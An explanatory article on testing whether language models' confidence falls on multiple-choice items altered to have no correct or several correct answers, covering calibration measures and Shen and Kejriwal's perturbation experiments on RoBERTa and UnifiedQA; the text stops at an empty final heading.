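# Testing whether a language model's confidence tracks the ambiguity of a question

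## Questions without one right answer, and what model confidence means

A large language model is a program that writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among them. Researchers can attach a confidence to a model's answer, which is the model's estimate of how likely that answer is to be correct. This number is useful if it tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Researchers mostly check this on questions with exactly one right answer. Many real questions have no right answer or several, and since 2022 a smaller body of work has altered test questions to create such cases and measured whether confidence changes.

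*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its test format with the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" Suppose the options are Barack Obama, George Washington, Jomo Kenyatta (the first president of Kenya, added here) and Michael Jackson. We call the question alone the prompt, and the question with its options an item. Small edits turn this item into three quite different ones.

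| Version | Prompt | Options | A sensible answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Who was the first president of the United States? | Obama, Washington, Kenyatta, Jackson | picks Washington |
| No correct option | Who was the first president of the United States? | Obama, Elvis Presley, Kenyatta, Jackson | says that none of them fits |
| Several correct answers | Who has been president of the United States? | Obama, Washington, Kenyatta, Jackson | picks Obama or Washington, without hesitation |
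| Two readings | Who was the first president? | Obama, Washington, Kenyatta, Jackson | asks which country |

A perturbation is an edit like this, made to see how the model responds. A no-answer item is one whose options are all wrong after the edit.

Abstention means declining to answer, whether by saying "I don't know", rejecting all the options or asking for clarification. It suits only some rows of the table. When either of two presidents would be a correct answer, abstaining is unhelpful. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Why Don't You Know?* with a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. Any desert animal will do, and the model can name one with confidence. When a question is unclear, they recommend asking the user what it means. The three open-weight models they tested seldom did so, and mostly settled on one reading and answered as if nothing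 were missing.

A question without one right answer differs from a clear question that the model can't answer. "Who was the third president of Botswana?" has one right answer that anyone can look up, and a model that doesn't know it should say so or search for it. But the model's uncertainty here may look the same as the uncertainty it should have about "Who was the first president?", which doesn't specify a country.

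Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when learning more cannot remove it and epistemic when learning more can. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. The odds of heads or tails on the next flip are fifty-fifty, and studying the coin further will not help, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give fifty-fifty odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary settles it, so the uncertainty is epistemic. For a language model, aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or in the true answers, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. A model can have the first without the second. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may know the answer and still produce several different valid responses.

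Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves call this somewhat blurry, because what counts as reducible depends on what one holds fixed. In the president question, no amount of historical knowledge reveals which country the user meant, but one more word from the user would. It is safer to say that more factual knowledge would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. No-answer items fit the scheme even less well. Whether Elvis Presley was the first president is not random, and a well-informed answerer has no doubt that every option is wrong. Any uncertainty comes from having to choose one. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, and these examples support that criticism.

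The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also too coarse to determine whether a model should ask a question, reject the options or just pick one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, pair aleatoric uncertainty with abstention, and epistemic uncertainty with retrieval or further training. Goloburda and colleagues instead treat abstention as a response to missing knowledge. Both approaches are defensible for some items.

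The literature uses "ambiguous" for all three altered rows of the table, so a finding about ambiguous questions in one sense may not apply to the others. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Formalism and Approach for Improving Robustness of Large Language Models*, call an item ambiguous when none of its options is correct. In AmbigQA, a widely used collection of search questions, the word means that a question has several plausible readings, as *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) explains. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, quote the AmbigQA question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) applies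 the term to questions for which different valid answers exist in the world.

### Four ways to read confidence

Researchers most commonly measure a model's confidence on multiple-choice items by starting from the probabilities it gives to the option letters as its next token. Suppose that on the original item these are 0.10 for Obama's letter, 0.48 for Washington's, and 0.01 each for Kenyatta's and Jackson's. They add up to 0.60, and the remaining 0.40 goes to tokens that are not option letters. Dividing each probability by 0.60 normalises them so that they sum to 1, giving about 0.17 for Obama, 0.80 for Washington, and under 0.02 for each of the others.

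The largest of these normalised figures, 0.80, is MaxProb, the probability the model gives to its top option. MaxProb summarises the whole distribution in one number. With four options, it cannot drop below 0.25, however hard the item is.

When a model writes a free-text answer of several tokens, researchers multiply the token probabilities. If "George" gets 0.9 and "Washington" then gets 0.9, the full answer gets 0.81. This method gives long answers lower scores, so many studies take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.9. Paraphrases also cause a problem, because they split the probability of one answer between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". This is one reason Kadavath and colleagues insist on showing the model its options.

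A second approach is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often each answer appears. If seven of ten answers are Washington, two are Obama and one is Kenyatta, the agreement is 0.7. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that this works even where a company does not disclose token probabilities. But a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

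Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a number. If it answers "Washington, 90% sure", its confidence is 0.9. These numbers can be nearly uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

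Some methods are hybrids. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true", which they call P(True). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the probabilities of the ten digits a model could write as the first decimal of its stated confidence, and computes a weighted average. If the probability is split evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 0.85. The paper also combines sampling with stated confidence by taking the majority answer and averaging the confidence stated in the samples that gave it.

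These readings of confidence can disagree, and no ranking of them has held up. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether stated or token confidence looked better could depend on the measurement method, even when the answers were identical.

A more basic difference for altered items is that the ideal value depends on whether confidence is read from the option probabilities or stated by the model. On a no-answer item with four options, normalised probabilities can do no better than 0.25 each, whereas a stated confidence can fall to zero. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2022) takes 0.25 each as the mark of a model with no bias. On an item with two correct presidents, an ideal model might give each a probability of 0.5; in general, as Goloburda and colleagues observe, N equally valid answers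 leave each with 1/N. Yet whichever president the model names is certain to be right, so a stated confidence of 100% would also be correct. A MaxProb of 0.5 can therefore be ideal when two answers are right, but it indicates uncertainty when only one is.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its rate of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

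$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this for every value of p with finitely many answers. The usual substitute is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares, within each bin, the average confidence with the share correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

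Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin m, $|B_m|$ is their number, and N is the number of answers overall. Take 100 answers in three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives 0.2 × 0.00 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.055. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, and wherever they differ, confidence is higher.

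A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This model got 71 of its 100 answers right, so if it had reported 0.71 on every one, its ECE would have been zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equally many predictions in each. Developers rarely publish ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

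### What an ordinary calibration test leaves out

Calibration is an average over a population of items, so it doesn't constrain how a model behaves on types of items missing from that population. Suppose a model puts 0.80 on its top option for each of 100 ordinary items and gets 80 right, for an ECE of zero. If it also puts 0.80 on its top option for each of 100 items with no correct answer, it gets none of those right. Accuracy across all 200 items is then 0.40 at confidence 0.80, so the same model has an ECE of 0.40.

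An observation by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 helps explain why a model that does so well on ordinary items would put 0.80 on a wrong option. Their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, as long as the options were labelled with letters. But the researchers noted that a model can achieve this by weighing the options against each other, without judging whether any of them is true.

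Suppose Presley replaces Washington in the earlier example and his letter gets a raw probability of 0.005, while the others stay at 0.10 for Obama, 0.01 for Kenyatta and 0.01 for Jackson. The letters now add up to only 0.125, so normalising gives Obama 0.10 / 0.125 = 0.80, exactly what Washington had when he was the right answer. The drop in the total raw probability on the option letters, from 0.60 to 0.125, was a sign that something was wrong, but normalising removed it.

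The 0.80 is defensible if it means the model's confidence in Obama given that exactly one of the four options is correct. Obama is then a reasonable choice because he did at least hold the office, and a model that has learned from tests in which one option is always right has good reason to assume the same here. But a confidence that depends on this assumption doesn't help in deciding whether to answer the question at all.

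Kadavath and colleagues tried to test this second judgement by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing the new option, and 20 worked examples in the prompt did not remove the bias. Each item still had a correct answer, which was "none of the above" when that option had replaced the true one, so these items are a milder challenge than items with no answer. However, the same model was quite well calibrated when it judged one proposed answer at a time as true or false, so the failure may be due as much to the format as to limits on what the model can distinguish.

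Standard benchmarks would not have exposed any of this because, as Shen and Kejriwal complained in 2023, most of them treat every item as having a definite correct answer. Some studies make this assumption openly. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, assumes that its datasets were curated to avoid ambiguity and that any remaining ambiguity is negligible. It may not be, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues count about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia benchmark, as ambiguous because they are underspecified. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found that methods for measuring uncertainty, which researchers typically test on unambiguous questions, perform worse on ambiguous ones.

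The experimenter therefore starts from an item with one right answer, records the model's confidence, changes only what makes the answer unique, and records the confidence again. Shen and Kejriwal apply this strictly in their 2022 experiments, altering either the prompt or the options in each perturbation, never both. Goloburda and colleagues do something similar with free-text questions, keeping subject and format comparable across versions because a shift in confidence might otherwise reflect only a change of topic. The next section covers important differences between the methods of altering items.

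If MaxProb on the president item stays at 0.80 after Washington is removed, confidence has not tracked the loss of the answer. A fall to about 0.25 is consistent with tracking, but confidence can also drop because the altered text looks odd or because the new wording touches on something the model does not know. Two comparisons help separate these explanations. Confidence should hardly change after a rewording that leaves the answer intact, and it should fall on a clear but difficult question, such as the one about Botswana, because the model does not know the answer.

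## How test items with no correct answer are made

In their 2022 experiments, Shen and Kejriwal altered multiple-choice items in four ways. Three of these leave the item with no correct option, and the fourth keeps the correct option but puts it in a longer list. They write an item as a pair,

$$I = (p, A), \qquad A = \{a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n\},$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $A$ is the set of n options, exactly one of them correct. Given an item, a model returns its choice $a'$ and a set of confidences $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_n\}$, one per option. The prompt need not be a question. In aNLI, one of their four benchmarks, it consists of two observations, and the options are two candidate explanations.

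Some perturbed items have no correct option but still contain the one that used to be correct, called the pseudo-correct option. Prior bias is the spread of the model's confidences across the options of an item with no correct option. It is zero when all the confidences are equal, and it grows as the model favours some options over others.

### Four recipes applied to one item

PIQA, another of the four benchmarks, tests everyday physical knowledge with two options per item. One of its prompts is "How do you turn on an ipad screen?", and the options are to press the volume button or the lock button. The table shows how each recipe changes this item. The borrowed texts about apples, rice, tables and dough were made up for this example, but real borrowed texts come from other PIQA items.

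| Recipe | Prompt | Options | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How do you turn on an ipad screen? | volume button; lock button | lock button |
| No-Question | (empty) | volume button; lock button | none |
| Wrong-Question | How do you stop a cut apple from browning? | volume button; lock button | none |
| No-Right-Answer | How do you turn on an ipad screen? | volume button; rub it with lemon juice | none |
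| Option-lengthening | How do you turn on an ipad screen? | lock button; rub it with lemon juice; rinse the rice; fold a napkin under the short leg; leave the dough somewhere warm | lock button |

The lock button is the pseudo-correct option in the No-Question and Wrong-Question versions. The No-Right-Answer version has no pseudo-correct option, because the recipe replaces the lock button with the correct answer to another item.

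Shen and Kejriwal use their Choice Paralysis probe as a control. They keep an item's correct option but replace the wrong ones with correct answers to other items, lengthening the list to 5, 10 or 15 options. An ideal model would stay as confident as before, since the right answer is still there. If confidence falls, the cause can't be a missing answer.

The control is confounded because it changes two things at once. On the iPad item, it removes the volume button, the only tempting wrong option, so the list of five may well be easier than the original pair. A closer match for No-Right-Answer would replace the volume button with the lemon juice and keep the lock button, so that the item contains the same out-of-place text but still has a correct answer.

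Shen and Kejriwal drew the fillers either at random or from the items whose prompts were most similar to the original. Similar prompts can share an answer, so a filler drawn from one may be correct. For example, "How do you turn off an ipad screen?" would also contribute "press the lock button". For a later version of the test, described in *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models* (2024), Shen and Kejriwal used the wrong options of the similar items instead and checked by hand that each list had only one right answer.

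In their 2023 paper, Shen and Kejriwal use the first three recipes, which they call "risk injection functions", for a different purpose. They apply them to ordinary items to produce training and test data for a rule that decides when a model should answer. They also use the altered items to measure what they call decision risk, which a model incurs by answering an item that has no correct option or by declining one that does. The 2024 paper drops No-Question because rules trained on it had not generalised to the other recipes. This failure is unsurprising, since an empty prompt is easy to recognise by its length alone.

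### Checking that no right answer remains

A borrowed prompt or option could happen to fit. To check for this, Shen and Kejriwal read a sample of 25 Wrong-Question items from each benchmark and found none that an option answered. They report similar checks for No-Right-Answer. Because the samples are small, finding no faults in 25 items is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a fault rate of up to about 11% in that benchmark, or about 3% if all four benchmarks are pooled.

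They also ran a variant of Wrong-Question in which the new prompt shared no words with the old one, and the results hardly changed. They repeated the random replacements five times and reported averages with standard errors. Repetition makes the results depend less on any one random draw, but it can't detect faults in the original items.

Such faults are fairly common in some benchmarks. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the labelled answer from 1,237 mathematics items in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, and then checked for items that might still have an answer. ChatGPT and Gemini screened the items, and the researchers made the final decisions. They threw out 119 items, 47 because the label looked wrong and 72 because another option could also be correct. One item asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans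 and 60 parrots. The labelled answer is "1:04", and removing it leaves "15:60", which is the same ratio. The researchers also threw out 60 items from a second set of 400 that covered many subjects.

Kim and Jung chose to discard items when in doubt, so some of the discarded items may have been fine. After the cleaning, the share of altered mathematics items on which GPT-5 picked one of the remaining options fell from 17.5% to 11.6%. Some of its apparent failures to notice a missing answer may therefore have been cases where it found another valid one.

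An option borrowed from a closely related question may also happen to be correct. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, merged the options of several questions about the same passage into one list. They then asked three models to look for correct options other than the labelled answer. At least two models named such an option for 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%). Borrowing options at random from a whole benchmark, as in No-Right-Answer, should produce fewer accidental correct answers.

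### Is 1/K the right ideal?

Shen and Kejriwal hold that if an altered item has K options, all wrong, an ideal model would give each a confidence of 1/K. They reason that without a correct option, the model has no grounds for preferring any of them, so it should choose at random. The ideal confidence is 0.5 on aNLI and PIQA, 0.33 on SocialIQA (three options, about people's motives and reactions) and 0.25 on HellaSwag (four options, about what happens next in a scene).

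Even if one accepts this ideal, an average of 1/K is weak evidence that a model meets it. Suppose a model always gives one PIQA option 0.9 and the other 0.1, and favours the pseudo-correct option on exactly half the items. Its average confidence in that option is 0.5, which equals 1/K, but it strongly favours one option on every item. To detect this, one has to look at the spread within each item, as in the definition of prior bias, or at MaxProb.

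The ideal itself is open to a more serious objection. Normalised probabilities are conditional on one of the options being right, as the Obama example in the previous section showed, and so they preserve only the ratios between options. Take someone who sees the No-Right-Answer version of the iPad item and gives the volume button a 2% chance of working and the lemon juice a 0.01% chance. This person is about 98% sure that neither is right. Normalising gives the volume button

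$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.0001} \approx 0.995.$$

A MaxProb of 0.995 is therefore compatible with recognizing that the item has no correct answer. The 1/K ideal requires the wrong options to seem equally wrong, which is different from recognizing that they are all wrong.

How much this matters depends on how the item was made. The ideal is most reasonable for Wrong-Question items, since pressing one button helps a cut apple no more than pressing the other.

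With No-Question, the options can reveal what the question was. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open-weight models only the answer options for items from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer letter, by as much as 33 percentage points. They found no evidence that memorised test items explained this. They also asked LLaMA-2 to guess the missing questions for items from ARC, a science benchmark, and then to answer its own guesses. In 43 cases it picked the right option and guessed a question that the options could answer, and 42% of those guesses matched the original question in meaning.

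A model that infers the missing question and favours its answer is behaving reasonably. Given only the options, LLaMA-2 chose the original answer on 58.5% of HellaSwag items. If its confidence in those choices had averaged 58.5%, it would have been well calibrated about the hidden question, and the supposedly ideal 25% would have been too low. But on the iPad item, a confidence of 0.5 in each option seems about right, because the two buttons could just as well answer a question about sound.

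Balepur and colleagues suggest that the HellaSwag figure is high because humans wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so style may distinguish them. The uneven confidence is therefore partly a result of how the benchmark was made. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, judges items with the same kind of test. A model answers from the options alone and guesses the missing question, and the guess is graded with a second prompt.

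The objection is strongest for No-Right-Answer. As Eltahir and colleagues note, test writers make the wrong options plausible for each particular question, and the recipe keeps these options alongside one from elsewhere. Their experiment shows how easily models dismiss unrelated options. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, five models averaged 76% on the ordinary four-option items. The average rose to 84% when each item had 20 options and all the wrong ones were correct answers to unrelated questions.

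Shen and Kejriwal recognise that the retained options tend to resemble the prompt more than the borrowed one does, and they count a preference for the retained options as a bias towards surface similarity. Some of that preference may be bias, but a button is also a better guess than lemon juice for turning on a screen. If a model rules out the borrowed option and is otherwise undecided, it will give each of the three retained options in HellaSwag a probability of 0.33. In PIQA only one option is retained, so the model's MaxProb will be 1.

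### Letting the model decline

One way around the problem is to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. The confidences then no longer have to sum to 1, and on an item with no correct answer, they should ideally all be close to zero. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that on ordinary multiple-choice questions, a model often just chooses the option it rates least wrong.

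Another is to give the model a way out and measure whether it takes it. Kim and Jung told models that a correct answer scores 4, a wrong answer −1 and the reply "ABSTAIN" 0. If the best option has a chance x of being right, choosing it has an expected score of

$$4x - (1 - x) = 5x - 1,$$

which is positive only when x is above 0.2. A model can prefer the volume button to the lemon juice as strongly as it likes, provided it also sees that the button's chance is below 20% and abstains. The rule also exposes an oddity in the 1/K ideal. A model with a confidence of 0.5 in each of two wrong options would, if it took those numbers as chances of being right, expect to gain 1.5 points by guessing.

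A model may pick a wrong option because it never knew the answer, and such a choice is little evidence of whether the model notices that the answer is missing. Kim and Jung therefore report separate results for the items that a model answered correctly in all three runs when the correct option was present. The earlier experiments would have benefited from this precaution.

The measured abstention rate depends on how the experimenter offers the option to abstain. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers from a set of QuALITY questions and presented the same questions in several formats. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, still chose a wrong answer 52% of the time when "none of these" appeared in the list, and 78% of the time when only the instructions allowed that reply. Listing "none of these" may lead a model to detect a missing answer it would otherwise overlook. These tests therefore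 measure both how often a model detects the fault and how readily it reports it, and a single format can't separate the two.

### Ambiguous or only defective?

Shen and Kejriwal call an item with no correct option ambiguous, while Wang and colleagues call it flawed. "Flawed" seems the better word for most of these items. The iPad question, for example, is clear and has a known answer, and a person who knows that answer can see that it is missing from the list.

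Rosa (2025), in *Rejecting the Question*, argues that rejecting a question differs from being undecided about it. A sensible person who is asked how bananas fly treats the question as having no true answer, rather than hesitating between several explanations. The same person may be undecided about whether Arnold Schwarzenegger likes porridge, because that question has a true answer but they don't know it.

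The *Questions* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example even closer to a multiple-choice item. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" presupposes that Jones lives in one of the three. The reply that he lives in none of them is a corrective answer, which most theorists don't count as a direct answer. "None of these" is also a corrective answer when given to a No-Right-Answer item, because it corrects the false presupposition that one of the options turns on an iPad.

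No-Question is closer to real ambiguity. It removes the prompt, so a model can reasonably be undecided about what the question was. The volume button answers one possible question and the lock button another, much as "Who was the first president?" has different answers for different countries. Shen and Kejriwal later dropped this method.

Shen and Kejriwal justify studying ambiguous items by citing clinical decisions and geopolitical forecasts, where experts disagree or the situation is still changing. But these cases call for a different response than items with no correct answer. Suppose specialists who see the same patient are split 60 to 40 between two diagnoses, and an item lists those two and two more that nobody believes. If the split is the best available evidence, a good model would put about 0.6 and 0.4 on the first two and almost nothing on the others. It would be wrong to put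 0.25 on each of the four or to answer "none of these".

Passing or failing on no-answer items therefore does not directly show how a model will handle expert disagreement. A model might pass because a borrowed option looks out of place, a clue that a disputed diagnosis does not offer. It might also fail because its normalised confidence must be assigned to the options offered, yet still divide its confidence sensibly between two serious diagnoses. Shen and Kejriwal (2024) call the injected risks "artificial" and say that they cover only a subset of the real ones.

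These items test whether a model notices a bad list of options, which is useful because users and retrieval systems can supply such lists. A test of expert disagreement instead needs items on which experts have disagreed and a record of how many held each view.

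## The first experiments: confidence when no option is correct

In 2022, Shen and Kejriwal tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that takes text as input but doesn't generate it. It outputs a confidence for each option in an item. They used a publicly available ensemble of RoBERTa models, fine-tuned (trained further) on the training items of each of their four benchmarks: aNLI, HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA. The ensemble's accuracy on ordinary test items averaged over 80%, not far from the best systems of the time. They then gave it altered test items without any more training, so it had not been trained on items where all the options are wrong.

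RoBERTa is tiny compared with current models, so its results don't show how one of them would perform. The experiments matter because they started this line of work and because some of the problems in interpreting them also affect newer studies.

### Two measures of bias

Shen and Kejriwal measure prior bias separately for each altered item. If the model gives its n options the confidences $c_1, \dots, c_n$, which sum to 1, the prior bias is

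$$\sigma'_C = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_i - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2}$$

For a two-option item with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 0.4. The paper calls the quantity a variance but writes it with the usual symbol for a standard deviation, which is the version shown here. A model has prior bias on a benchmark if one can reject the hypothesis that the spread is zero. This criterion is very easy to meet because a neural network almost never gives two options exactly equal confidence, so the size of the bias is more informative than its existence.

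Most of the published results use a simpler measure, pseudo-accuracy: the share of altered items on which the model picks the pseudo-correct option. If the iPad item now asks about browning apples and the model still picks the lock button, that counts towards its pseudo-accuracy. The ideal is again 1/K, which is also chance level, but a model can average 1/K and still have strong preferences on individual items.

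### With the wrong prompt, or none

The table shows RoBERTa's pseudo-accuracy after Shen and Kejriwal removed the prompt (No-Question) or replaced it with the prompt from another item (Wrong-Question). The last column rescales the Wrong-Question result so that chance is 0% and always picking the original answer is 100%.

| Benchmark | Ideal (chance) | No-Question | Wrong-Question | Wrong-Question, rescaled |
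|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 44% |
| aNLI | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 18% |
| HellaSwag | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 48% |
| SocialIQA | 0.33 | near chance | 0.40 | 10% |

All four Wrong-Question results differ significantly from both chance and the model's accuracy on the original items. RoBERTa does use the prompt, but on PIQA and HellaSwag it often picks the old answer even without it. Shen and Kejriwal call PIQA the clearest case of bias, but HellaSwag shows slightly more bias after rescaling for chance, because its chance level is only 0.25.

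Removing the prompt lowered confidence in the pseudo-correct option on every benchmark, but never all the way to 1/K. On PIQA, the distribution of confidences looked much the same with and without a prompt. On SocialIQA, the average without a prompt came close to the ideal 0.33. On HellaSwag and aNLI, the confidences became more spread out, which suggests that the model's confidence depended on the prompt for some items but not others.

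An irrelevant prompt lowered confidence in the old answer a little more than an empty one did, by 0.015 on PIQA and up to 0.060 on HellaSwag. Shen and Kejriwal suggest that the mismatched prompt makes the model reconsider. It may instead add noise to the information the model gets from the options alone.

### With the right answer removed

No-Right-Answer items have no pseudo-correct option, so Shen and Kejriwal compare average confidences instead, using two differences.

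ANC − RAC is the average confidence in the wrong options of the original item minus the confidence in the right one. A perfect model would score −1. RoBERTa's scores tended towards −1 on almost all the benchmarks, as expected from its accuracy.

ANC′ − SAC is the average confidence in the altered item's original wrong options minus the confidence in the borrowed option. Shen and Kejriwal's ideal is 0, because all of these options are wrong. RoBERTa's score was positive on all four benchmarks. It was highest on aNLI, where RoBERTa chose the borrowed option on only 13% of items, compared with 37% on PIQA.

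The paper calls its error bars for these differences standard errors, but at 0.37 to 0.75 they are too large. A difference between two confidences lies between −1 and 1, so with the 1,532 test items of aNLI, the standard error of the average difference can't exceed about 0.03. The bars probably show how much the difference varies from item to item, which would mean that the preference for the retained options was far from uniform.

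Shen and Kejriwal attribute the preference to surface similarity. In their aNLI example, the prompt is about someone called Kat, the retained explanation mentions Kat, and the borrowed one is about Jim. If the model has to choose, picking the explanation about Kat is hardly a mistake, which is the previous section's objection to the 1/K ideal. It is more useful to ask whether the model's overall confidence reveals that something is wrong with the item.

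### Can a confidence threshold detect altered items?

Shen and Kejriwal tested this with MaxProb, the confidence in the top option. They took half of a benchmark's test items, mixed the originals with altered versions, and used the average MaxProb of the mixture as a threshold. On the other half, they classified an item as original if its MaxProb was above the threshold and as altered otherwise. The table shows the threshold in brackets and the share of items classified correctly, which would be 0.50 by guessing.

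| Benchmark | No-Question | Wrong-Question | No-Right-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 0.59 (0.88) | 0.64 (0.86) | 0.46 (0.92) |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 (0.82) | 0.61 (0.80) | 0.62 (0.80) |
| PIQA | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.55 (0.76) | 0.41 (0.81) |
| SocialIQA | 0.70 (0.70) | 0.60 (0.74) | 0.55 (0.76) |

The average across the benchmarks is 0.60 for both No-Question and Wrong-Question items and 0.51 for No-Right-Answer items, where the threshold did about as well as chance.

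The thresholds also put a floor under the model's confidence on altered items, which the paper doesn't report directly. The following is a derivation, and it assumes that the mixture held equally many original and altered items. The threshold T is then halfway between the two average MaxProbs, and since the average for original items can't be above 1,

$$\text{average MaxProb on altered items} = 2T - \text{average on original items} \;\ge\; 2T - 1.$$

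T is 0.92 for No-Right-Answer items on aNLI, so MaxProb averaged at least 0.84 on them. These items have two options, and Shen and Kejriwal's ideal is 0.5. The 0.84 figure assumes that MaxProb averaged 1, its maximum, on the original items. If it averaged 0.95 on those, it averaged 0.89 on the No-Right-Answer items.

With equal numbers of original and altered items, an accuracy below 0.5 means that more altered items than original ones passed the confidence threshold. The difference between the two shares is 1 − 2A, where A is the accuracy. On PIQA, A is 0.41, so altered items passed the threshold 18 percentage points more often than original ones. RoBERTa was often more confident after the right answer had been removed, which fits the earlier point that a borrowed option is easy to dismiss and leaves the other PIQA option with no plausible alternative.

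A better threshold than the average might have improved some of these results, but it would not have helped on PIQA, where a useful rule would probably have to flag items with high confidence rather than low. Shen and Kejriwal (2024) tried a threshold on the standard deviation of the confidences instead and got almost the same accuracies, from 0.41 to 0.64. For two-option items the results had to match, because the confidences are c and 1 − c, with c the larger, and their standard deviation, c − 0.5, ranks items exactly as MaxProb does.

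### Three comparison models

Shen and Kejriwal repeated the tests on three other models to find out whether the bias was specific to their fine-tuned RoBERTa. The most capable was UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions in many formats. They used it without fine-tuning it on the individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Chance | Original items | No-Question | Wrong-Question |
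|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| aNLI | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| SocialIQA | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

UnifiedQA's pseudo-accuracies are mostly closer to chance than RoBERTa's, which Shen and Kejriwal call a promising sign. But because UnifiedQA was so slow, they tested it on only three samples of 50 items per benchmark. With 150 items, a result near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so 0.58 on PIQA is barely distinguishable from chance. On HellaSwag, the model was also much weaker to begin with, and a model that can't find the right answer has less of a preference to carry over. When the right answer was missing from a PIQA item, UnifiedQA chose the borrowed option even less often than RoBERTa (26% of the time, compared with 37%).

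The other two models were XLNet, a 2019 model with a different design, and RoBERTa without fine-tuning. Both had pseudo-accuracies at chance level on all the altered items, which is the ideal result. But they were also at chance on the original items, so they looked unbiased only because they were guessing throughout. On the original items, XLNet scored 0.51 on aNLI, 0.52 on PIQA, 0.34 on SocialIQA and 0.24 on HellaSwag, and the untuned RoBERTa was within a few points of those scores on each dataset.

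RoBERTa has the bias after fine-tuning and not before, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning causes it, because fine-tuning also taught RoBERTa to do the task. In the usual software for such models, the layer that scores the options starts with random weights, so we can't tell from an untuned model's choices what it learned in its original training. A fairer comparison needs a model that can answer the original items without having trained on the benchmark. UnifiedQA comes closer to this, and it showed some bias.

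### Longer lists of options

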